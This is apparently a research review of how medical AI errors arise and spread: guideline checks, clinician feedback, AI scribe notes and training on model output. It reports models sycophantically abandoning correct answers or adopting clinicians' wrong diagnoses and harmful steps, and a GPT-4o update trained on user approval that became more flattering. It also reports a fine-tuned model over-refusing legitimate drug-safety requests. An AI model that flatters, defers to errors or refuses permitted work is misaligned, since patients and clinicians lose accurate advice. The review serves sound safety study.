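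The researchers repeated this with four ways of searching the guidelines and three runs of each, which produced 1,920 final answers. They then reviewed by hand all 606 claims that the checker had flagged in the first round:

| What the review found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
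| Another source supported the claim | 50 |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the alarms were therefore real errors by the study's definition. The 37 claims from other editions form a separate category in the study, although a hospital would want such a checker to find outdated recommendations.

After correction, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still contained a flagged claim that was wrong. The paper calls this a roughly tenfold reduction, but it compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Those answers contained 49 wrong claims, so the number of wrong claims fell to about a sixth of the original 284.

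Correction had introduced 17 of those 49 errors (35%). This can happen when the checker wrongly flags a correct claim and the rewriting model then changes it, for example by replacing a correct threshold with a wrong one. A more accurate checker would probably prevent many of these errors, even with the same rewriting model.

The 1.7% also leaves out errors that the checker never flagged. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the models' verdicts, and from this Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Each answer had about seven accepted claims. If the errors are spread evenly, about a fifth of the answers contained an error that the checker missed, though the confidence interval gives a range of 5% to 40%.

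Repeating the check catches more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the distinct errors that the review confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These figures exclude errors that every run missed.

### Why an old threshold is easier to catch than an invention

The review found 59 distinct errors among the flagged claims. Of these, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold or dose, and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six attributed a statement to a part of the guideline that does not contain it. Masimov and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 mostly reproduced memorised values from an older guideline, a neighbouring threshold or a similar group of patients. They did not trace each wrong number to its source, so it is unclear how many came from superseded editions.

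An outdated threshold that a model repeats from its training is relatively easy to catch because the current guideline has a number for the same decision. In the hepatitis B case, a claim that treatment starts at 20,000 units would lead the search to the passage that gives 2,000, and even a simple program could detect the contradiction. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a check on numbers and on the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors that the doctor found among the accepted claims. One of these gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

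A model may invent a statement about something the guideline doesn't cover. If it makes up a special rule for patients with a certain gene, for example, the search returns passages on related subjects that neither mention nor contradict the rule. The checker labels the claim unverifiable, and the system leaves it in the answer because it rewrites only claims that a passage contradicts.

For this reason, the small number of inventions in the study doesn't show that they were rare. The hand review covered claims the checker had flagged as contradicted, and the doctor's review covered claims it had marked as supported. Neither included the unverifiable claims, where inventions were most likely to end up. Rewriting or deleting every unverifiable claim would remove more inventions, but it would also remove correct statements that the guideline doesn't mention. Drug names are an exception because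 a register of licensed medicines is meant to be complete for its country, so a missing name is good evidence of an error.

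## How can clinicians' use of a model reinforce its bad advice?

Clinicians can reinforce a model's bad advice in three ways. First, a clinician states a mistaken belief, the model agrees, and within minutes the clinician is surer of it. Second, a developer treats clinicians' ratings and light edits as approval and uses them to adjust the model for the product's next version. Third, over months, clinicians come to trust a tool, check it less and send fewer corrections. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this, mostly in simulations and short trials, but nobody appears to have documented a complete feedback loop in a medical product.

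### How a model comes to agree with a mistake

A model can go along with a false statement even when it could have identified the statement as false. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, described earlier, tested this by asking for a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should switch to the generic version, which is the same drug. Telling a model that it could refuse was at best a partial remedy.

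Refusals became much more common when the prompt also told the model to recall how the two names were related. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then each refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-70B refused 46, and GPT-4o-mini refused 31. But this reminder works only if the person writing the prompt knows which fact the user will get wrong.

Fine-tuning worked more generally. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of such requests paired with good refusals, then tested it on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples. It refused all 100, compared with 12 before training. However, it complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and Llama3-8B complied with only 12 after the same training. Half of these requests concerned real drug safety recalls. The researchers call this a successful balance, but a hospital might not want a tool that refuses a quarter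 of legitimate requests.

Models also abandon correct answers more often when users claim medical expertise. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) put 500 health questions to five open models and had a simulated user contradict the correct answers with a false claim. On average, the models abandoned 9% of their correct answers when the user claimed to be a physician and about 5% when the user claimed to be a layperson. The models differed widely. When the user claimed to be a physician, the rate was 0.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and 21% for a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

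Even when the prompt included the verified answer, as it would with a perfect retrieval system, the models abandoned 6.3% of their correct answers, compared with 7.8% without it. Challenges that cited invented guidelines were less effective than bare assertions, perhaps because the models spent more of their reasoning examining the evidence. A model may therefore be more likely to abandon a correct answer when a doctor simply insists than when the doctor cites a bad source. The questions came from US government health websites, so the rates may differ for real clinical decisions.

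A user's mistake can introduce a fabricated name. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the model Gemma-3-27B first gave the correct diagnosis. After the simulated patient claimed to have "Vorliera syndrome", which does not exist, the model made that its leading diagnosis within one turn.

### When the clinician's reasoning is wrong

Doctors often give a model their own diagnosis and plan along with the facts of a case. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed a case first without a clinician's notes, then with notes from a fictional clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. The prompt told the model to do its own analysis.

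With the misleading notes, the models listed the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 10.4 for GPT-5 without step-by-step reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected. Notes from an expert raised the average by 20.4 points, but those notes contained the right diagnosis, so the models may have copied it.

The misleading notes also recommended next steps, which clinicians had rated for their potential to harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs lowered the average for potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

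An easier remedy is for the clinician to admit doubt. When the notes began with a statement like "I am not confident in my reasoning", GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the diagnoses they had lost, and they still benefited from expert notes. But admitting doubt did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. The remedy also depends on clinicians recognizing their doubt, so those who are wrong but confident won't add the warning.

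### How much is a model's agreement worth?

Agreement is evidence only if the model agrees more often with correct beliefs than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

Odds of being right after agreement = odds before × P(model agrees | clinician right) / P(model agrees | clinician wrong)

Lopez and colleagues measured something close to these two probabilities by arguing with the models about their diagnoses. When the clinician argued for a different diagnosis, GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one 100% of the time, and from the right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 1.03, so a clinician who was 60% sure of a diagnosis before the conversation should be only 61% sure after GPT-4o agrees.

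GPT-5 with reasoning switched in about 27% of cases in the first situation and 6% to 7% in the second, a ratio of roughly four. Its agreement would justify raising a clinician's confidence from 60% to about 86%, though this estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of cases. GPT-5's agreement is stronger evidence because it switches less readily, but that also means it rejected nearly three quarters of the clinician's valid corrections.

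A clinician usually can't tell whether a tool has reached the same conclusion independently or copied theirs. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 US doctors worked on diagnostic cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some gave the model their own diagnoses first. The system prompt told it to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the researchers noticed that it seemed to be copying. In 29 cases where the model had received the doctor's three diagnoses, its supposedly independent list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched cases where it had not received them.

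Of the doctors who gave their diagnoses first, 97% said the model's recommendations had made them more confident. Some of that confidence probably came from seeing their own ideas repeated. Even so, the tool helped on balance, as scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of these doctors' cases and fell in 12. The trial didn't measure whether doctors became surer of diagnoses that were wrong.

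The evidence for that last link comes from studies of non-clinicians. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Those who used an ordinary chatbot found the rule less often and became too confident in their guesses, just as those did whose chatbot was instructed to supply only confirming examples. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs in problem-solving tasks. Doctors have more knowledge to help them resist bad advice, so the effect on them may be smaller.

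### From ratings to the next version

A mistake made in one conversation can affect other users if the developer uses that conversation to train the model. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case. OpenAI says that during reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and software scores them with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

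The update added users' ratings to these signals, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published shortly before the fuller account, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had no pre-launch test that specifically tracked sycophancy. It has since promised to add one and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users like the model.

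A simple calculation shows when approval becomes dangerous. Suppose that training scores each answer as follows, where w is the weight given to approval:

Reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a correct answer that contradicts the doctor gets 1 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a wrong answer that agrees with the doctor gets 0 and 0.8. The wrong answer scores higher overall only if w, the weight on approval, is above 0.71, so a good quality check gives strong protection. But if the quality check relies on a superseded guideline, it may score both answers equally, and the wrong answer then scores higher at any w above zero. Doctors' ratings therefore do the most damage on errors that the developer's other checks also miss.

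Users seem to give lower ratings to models that disagree with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of nearly 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which differed only in their system prompts. One prompt told the model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user pressed it with false claims on a standard test, this version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without a special prompt and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

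The participants did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Their ratings would therefore have discouraged a developer from making the model more accurate but would not have rewarded extra flattery. These participants discussed policy questions or wrote emails, and doctors may value being contradicted more when a patient's safety depends on it. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with clinicians rating medical answers.

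### Do medical products learn from clinicians' feedback?

At least one widely used type of medical product, the AI scribe, learns from clinicians' feedback in a broad sense. Abridge, which sells one, says on its support page that it uses clinician feedback to improve note quality. Abridge's *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* says that the company continually collects comments, star ratings and clinicians' edits, including after full release. Abridge calls the edits implicit feedback.

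These statements don't establish that the company uses the edits to train the model's weights. It could also use the edits to choose test cases, find bugs or rewrite a prompt. An engineer who reads a complaint can check whether the doctor was right, but automatic training on thousands of edits may include no such check.

Microsoft's scribe, Dragon Copilot, lets doctors rate the product and comment on AI-generated content. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*, the product also adapts to each user, using data such as voice patterns to improve transcription. This is much less risky than adapting to a doctor's prescribing habits.

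Edits are in some ways better feedback than ratings, because an edit can contain the right answer. But when a doctor signs a note without editing it, the record doesn't show whether the doctor read it and agreed, overlooked an error, or signed in a hurry.

Abridge has a partial safeguard. Before a wide release, new models must pass a blinded test of clinicians' judgement and then a trial with specially trained users who edit with particular care. These checks should catch careless approval but are less likely to catch a mistake that most clinicians share, such as a dose they learned before the guideline changed.

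### What happens when doctors receive wrong advice

Doctors can stop a feedback loop by correcting the model's errors, but only if they notice them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, is the most direct test of whether doctors notice a language model's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

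Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

| Measure, averaged over all six cases | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
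|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right diagnosis as first choice | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the wrong advice affected only the cases that contained it, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, not with having no AI. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, but the course clearly wasn't enough to prevent the harm.

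Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The sequence resembles a deployed tool that works well for a while and then fails on something new, although the experiment did not test a language model.

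Both experiments showed that doctors miss errors, but neither followed them over months to see whether they miss more as time passes. Their vigilance could plausibly decline further as a tool proves reliable, and Microsoft lists over-reliance on generated text among its concerns about Dragon Copilot.

Other trials suggest that wrong advice misleads doctors less often when it is rare. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, GPT-5's suggestions helped doctors list the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, up from 37.2%. Doctors seldom changed a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so doctors would have done better on average by following it more closely.

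Clinicians may also ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in working clinics, experts reviewed 1,000 cases where the model had warned that something in the clinician's record looked wrong or harmful. They judged 92% of the model's outputs to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. Clinicians may have resisted these warnings more than they would a suggested diagnosis because the warnings contradicted what they had already written. If a developer treated ignored warnings as disapproval during training, the model could become less willing to contradict clinicians.

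Wrong advice can also distort what doctors learn from their own patients. In one experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly labelled some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective in them. Their treatment decisions had produced what looked like support for the label. Freezing the model would not prevent this reinforcement, because it doesn't require retraining.

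### Can a better interface help?

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomized 72 doctors with AI training, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced these scores. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

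Part of the gain may have come simply from the extra information, since a red light means that other models disagree. The method would probably work less well for errors that many models share. All 28 models in Epstein's test gave a wrong answer about the changed vaccine recommendation, so a panel of three might well have shown a green light for the old rule.

The kind of explanation also matters. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, written reasoning helped doctors find and correct a language model's errors in radiology cases. The difference may be that a written argument contains claims a doctor can check against the patient's findings. When a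 model tends to conform to the doctor's view, Lopez and colleagues suggest getting its opinion before entering one's own. This keeps the doctor's mistakes from influencing the model's answer, but the doctor may then be influenced by errors in that answer.

### Why a complete loop would be hard to see

Fewer corrections can mean that a model has improved or that doctors have stopped checking. Suppose an AI scribe writes 1,000 notes a month and 50 contain a wrong dose. If doctors correct 60% of the errors and edit nothing else, the developer receives 30 corrections, and 20 errors remain among 970 unedited notes (2.1%). If doctors later correct only 20%, the developer receives 10 corrections, and 40 errors remain among 990 unedited notes (4.0%).

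The number of corrections has fallen by two thirds, which looks like progress, but the model has not changed. For the same reason, the share of drafts that doctors accept is a weak measure of quality. If the developer then trains on unedited notes as examples of good work, the share of bad examples will be nearly double what it was. The next version may make the error more often, and doctors who have stopped checking are unlikely to report it.

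To demonstrate such a loop, researchers would have to trace a particular piece of wrong advice from the clinicians who accepted it to the training data, then compare the new model with one trained without those data. Probably only the vendor has the necessary records. The GPT-4o episode comes closest to such a demonstration, since users' approval was used in training and the new model was more sycophantic. But ChatGPT is a general chatbot, and using the ratings was only one of several changes in that update.

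## Can errors in AI-written records return in later outputs?

An error in an AI-written note can return when a later model reads the patient's record, or when a developer uses the record to train or test another model. Experiments have produced both effects. Researchers have found many errors in text that clinicians copied in real hospital records, but nobody appears to have traced an AI scribe's error from the visit into a later AI output.

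### One wrong drug name, step by step

Suppose a patient takes hydroxyzine for itching, and an AI scribe mishears the name and writes hydralazine, a blood pressure drug. The doctor is running late and signs the note. The note is now part of the medical record, and nothing in it shows that the drug name was misheard.

Six months later the patient goes into hospital, and a model summarizes the record for the admitting doctor. The model has the note but not the recording, so it lists hydralazine among the patient's medicines. It may also add high blood pressure to the diagnoses, because hydralazine treats it. The discharge letter repeats both, and the family doctor's practice copies them into its files. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports a real case in which a patient found a scribe's false claim of drug use in a letter.

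A developer may later train a model on the record, which would add one more text linking hydralazine with itching to the training data. A hospital may also use the record as the answer key for a test of AI scribes, in which case a scribe that correctly writes hydroxyzine would lose a mark.

By now the wrong name is in the note, the summary, the letter and the practice's files. A doctor who doubts the note can check the letter, but the letter agrees only because it was derived from the note. Suppose a note is ten times as likely to list hydralazine if the patient takes it as if the patient doesn't. By Bayes' rule, one mention multiplies the odds that the patient takes it by 10. Four independent mentions would multiply the odds by 10,000, but one mention copied into four documents should still multiply them by only 10. Neither a doctor nor a model can distinguish independent mentions from copies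 unless the record shows where each statement came from.

Copying also removes clues such as the itching, which the first note mentions but a bare list of medicines leaves out.

### How far could errors build up?

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how errors could accumulate. Let e be the share of notes that contain an error. Then for the next round of notes:

next e = b + r(1 − c)e

Here b is the share of notes with a new error, r is the share of old errors that people or software carry forward, and c is the share of those that someone catches. Suppose that b is 2% and r is 0.8:

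| Round of notes | Clinicians catch 30% (c = 0.3) | Clinicians catch 10% (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Eventually | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The share of notes with an error stops changing when new errors balance the ones that disappear, at e = b / (1 − r(1 − c)). The scribe makes new errors at the same rate in both columns, but the final share is more than 50% higher when clinicians check less, as automation bias might lead them to do.

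The formula treats c as fixed, although an error that appears in four documents is probably harder to catch than one that appears once. It leaves out new errors caused by old ones, such as the diagnosis of high blood pressure. It also does not account for how serious an error is, or the chance that someone corrects it in one document while copies remain in others.

The model's most important omission may be that a summary draws on many earlier notes, while each note in the model draws on only one. If every note drew on two earlier notes with unrelated errors, the carry-forward factor in the first column would double from 0.56 to 1.12, and the share would rise to about half of all notes. This is an extreme case, because real notes about the same patient overlap heavily, but it shows how much the low figure of 4.5% depends on the assumptions.

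### When a model reads what another model wrote

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested the reading step on 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records that predates language models. One model made two versions of each record. It reworded a passage in both, and in the second it also added a diagnosis that the record did not contain, phrased as an open possibility. Another model then wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary from each version.

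The planted diagnosis returned in 25% of the main reader model's summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main disease and in 16% when it rarely does. This difference could be due to chance. Rates for five other reader models ranged from 2.5% to 31%. Standard summary-quality scores did not detectably change, so a hospital that tracked only those scores would have missed the problem.

The readers almost never presented the possible diagnosis as confirmed, doing so in at most 0.6% of the summaries. This counts against the idea that models state an error with more certainty each time they repeat it. However, the experiment covered only one step, and a drug name in a list of medicines isn't marked "possible" in the first place.

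A doctor on the team also reviewed 24 of the cases and judged only 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the doctor thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the records. When these made up half of the text, an LLM judge rated the final summaries about half a point less accurate, on a five-point scale, than when snippets copied from human notes made up that half. This difference is only about half the usual variation between two runs of the same model. Human text that a model had reworded had no such effect, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

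### When developers train on model-written text

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse. When each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, the models gradually lose information about the real data, as summarized in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the end state, total collapse, as a model that assigns all its probability to a single token.

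Rare findings disappear first, and chance alone can cause this. Suppose a finding occurs in 1 of 2,000 reports and each generation trains on 5,000 reports from its predecessor. Even if every model copies frequencies perfectly, there is an 8% chance that the first set of reports contains no example. If that happens, the finding can't return, because no later model trains on an example of it. After four generations, the chance that the finding has disappeared is 39%.

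The way models choose words can speed this up. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that feedback is more stable when a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. If 70% of notes name one drug and 30% name another, a model that samples will roughly keep those proportions, but a model that always writes the most likely name will use the first drug every time, and a successor trained on its notes won't learn the second.

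He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested this on medical text. They trained a model on real documents, had it write synthetic ones, and trained the next model only on those. Each new model started from the same original weights, so any loss had to come from the data.

In an experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 216,307 chest X-ray reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200 in four generations. Mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample that the researchers examined. The researchers also trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 glaucoma records. Its vocabulary more than tripled, which a monitor tracking vocabulary size would have recorded as an improvement, but much of the growth was irrelevant words. Terms for the types of glaucoma fell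 by 79%, and the names of glaucoma drugs such as timolol and latanoprost gradually disappeared.

The models also became badly calibrated. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the last generation of the model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports, which is close to certainty, and 211.5 on real ones.

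In another part of the study, models wrote reports from 9,781 real chest X-rays using wording learned from earlier models' reports. According to He and colleagues, false reassurance ("no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality) rose from 13% to 40%. The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper contradicts itself. In one passage, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the last model reports a pneumothorax in 95% of all images and also classifies 95% as normal.

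### How much human-written text prevents the loss?

He and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with some real reports in every generation's training data. The first model, which learned only from real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real text. These are the results four generations later:

| Share of real reports in training | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
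| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

By this measure, 25% real data prevents almost all of the damage. But vocabulary was no better with 25% real data (43 words) than with none (62 words). A filter that kept the synthetic reports most similar to real ones, along with the most unusual real reports, raised vocabulary to 93 words, still a tiny fraction of the original. Producing up to five times as many synthetic reports made perplexity worse. He and colleagues conclude that at least 50% to 75% real data may be necessary, but the right share depends on what a developer wants to preserve.

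The main experiments are a worst case because they add no new human writing after the first generation, and no doctor corrects the output before the next model trains on it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* describes 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which each model trained on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far, and collapse did not occur. Accumulating data this way is closer to how a hospital archive grows, because hospitals keep their old notes.

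AI-written notes also usually have a human source, such as a conversation or an earlier note, which helps preserve information. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small models rewrite 4.6 million real notes. Programs trained and tested on the rewritten notes predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as those using the originals. They were 4% to 10% worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes, because the rewriting had dropped details. In a small sample of long notes, one model's versions kept only about 31% of the facts.

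Even so, adding rewritten notes to real ones improved the coding of rare diagnoses. Model-written text can therefore help with rare conditions if it is used alongside real examples. The notes were rewritten only once, so this result doesn't show what happens after several rounds.

As AI scribes spread, the notes that are certainly human-written will increasingly be old ones. A developer who uses them to prevent model collapse may also bring back superseded treatments, unless someone filters the notes for outdated advice. These studies do not measure that risk.

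### Prediction models that spoil their own data

Researchers knew of a related problem before hospitals used language models. Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors treat the patient more intensively, and the patient survives. The record now links a dangerous set of test results with survival. A new model trained on such records underestimates the danger of those results. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that replacing a risk score in this way makes the new score's estimates wrong, and that performance can worsen even when the method of fitting the model improves.

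In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the effect with data from 130,000 patients. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care, and 5% of its correct warnings prevented the death. After one round of retraining, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identified, fell from 44% to 27%. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe died of neglect, so successful treatment was not the only cause of the decline.

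Removing or marking the affected patients in the data did not fully repair the damage. Both remedies also require hospitals to know whose care a model influenced. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking this.

A model can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance.

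Measured accuracy is a poor guide in both situations. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated effective treatment in response to a model's warnings and found that the model's measured accuracy fell even though its real ability had not changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while its use harms patients.

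Language models and prediction models both change the data that later models learn from, and nobody can undo this without knowing which records were affected. But a prediction model's data can be misleading even when every entry is true, since the patient with the dangerous test results really did survive after treatment. Checking the chart for mistakes would not help, so a developer has to account for the treatment instead. When an AI scribe writes the wrong drug name, the entry is false, and someone can correct it by checking the recording or asking the patient. A false entry can also mislead the next model that reads the record, without any retraining.

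The two kinds of loop can merge. If a hospital doctor trusts the letter and prescribes hydralazine, the patient starts taking it and the record becomes accurate.

### What researchers have seen in hospital records

Errors spread through medical records long before AI scribes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied 60,127 notes from an American intensive care unit. Copied text rose from 42% of trainee doctors' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes with test results, orders and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of them. One copied sentence still said that doctors were stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, although they had restarted it.

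We can't use these figures to estimate r in the carry-forward formula, the share of errors that survive into the next note. Most of the 521 errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan, and only 58 were outdated statements. The study does show that signing a note is a weak check. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians admitted that they sometimes forgot to update copied text.

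AI scribes might reduce this kind of copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from 14 emergency departments that had introduced Abridge's scribe. Copied text appeared in 9.4% of the AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so the visits with and without it may have differed, and the study did not measure the notes' accuracy. A scribe could reduce r by replacing copied text with a fresh account of the visit, but still raise b by adding new errors.

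Evidence from real use is also limited for prediction models. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of a model used in Scotland. Family doctors could see the previous version's scores and may have acted on them, so the data used to develop the new version may reflect the old one's influence.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, call for studies that follow errors from the visit to the signed note and then into referrals, orders and AI summaries. They warn that omissions are especially hard to catch, because a note doesn't show what is missing. Such a study could replace the invented values of r and c with measured ones.

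## How often do these errors occur in real use, and do they grow over time?

Nobody knows how often these errors occur in live care, and no published study appears to show that they become more common after deployment. Published error rates range from under 2% to 97%, largely because studies differ in whether they count sentences, notes, patients or products, and in how serious a mistake must be to count. The most careful counts come from tests outside live care, and the reports closest to patients have the least reliable ones.

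### Reports from patients and clinicians

England's health service uses 27 AI scribes, and patients are often the ones who notice their errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four cases that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England collected. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. A second dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", so the patient heard of nerve damage that the test had not found. A third recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The fourth left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

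Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people chose to send in. The stories show that clinicians miss some errors. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many consultations they represent, and people with a complaint are more likely to write in.

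Other errors never reach the watchdog. Of the 2,795 people polled who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but patients who don't know about a scribe won't report its mistakes. Healthwatch England also says it is unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do. One person found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

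A single case can still show that serious harm is possible. In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT and then replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid from bromide poisoning. The doctors did not have a record of the conversation, so they could not check what he had asked or what ChatGPT had answered.

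In a 2025 survey of 70 clinicians by Kim and colleagues, 91.8% said they had come across a medical hallucination. The sample is small, and some people may have skipped the question, since no whole number out of 70 rounds to 91.8%. The figure is also weak evidence of how often hallucinations occur, because it includes everyone who has ever seen one. If 1% of a model's answers contained a hallucination, a clinician who read 250 answers would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. The share of clinicians who had seen one would rise every year as they read more answers, even if the models stayed the same.

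Doctors who use a scribe every day say they constantly make small corrections. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, most GPs said they had to review and adjust nearly every summary, and almost all said the tool did not summarize the physical examination correctly. Quality tended to be lower for phone calls, follow-up visits and patients who switched between languages.

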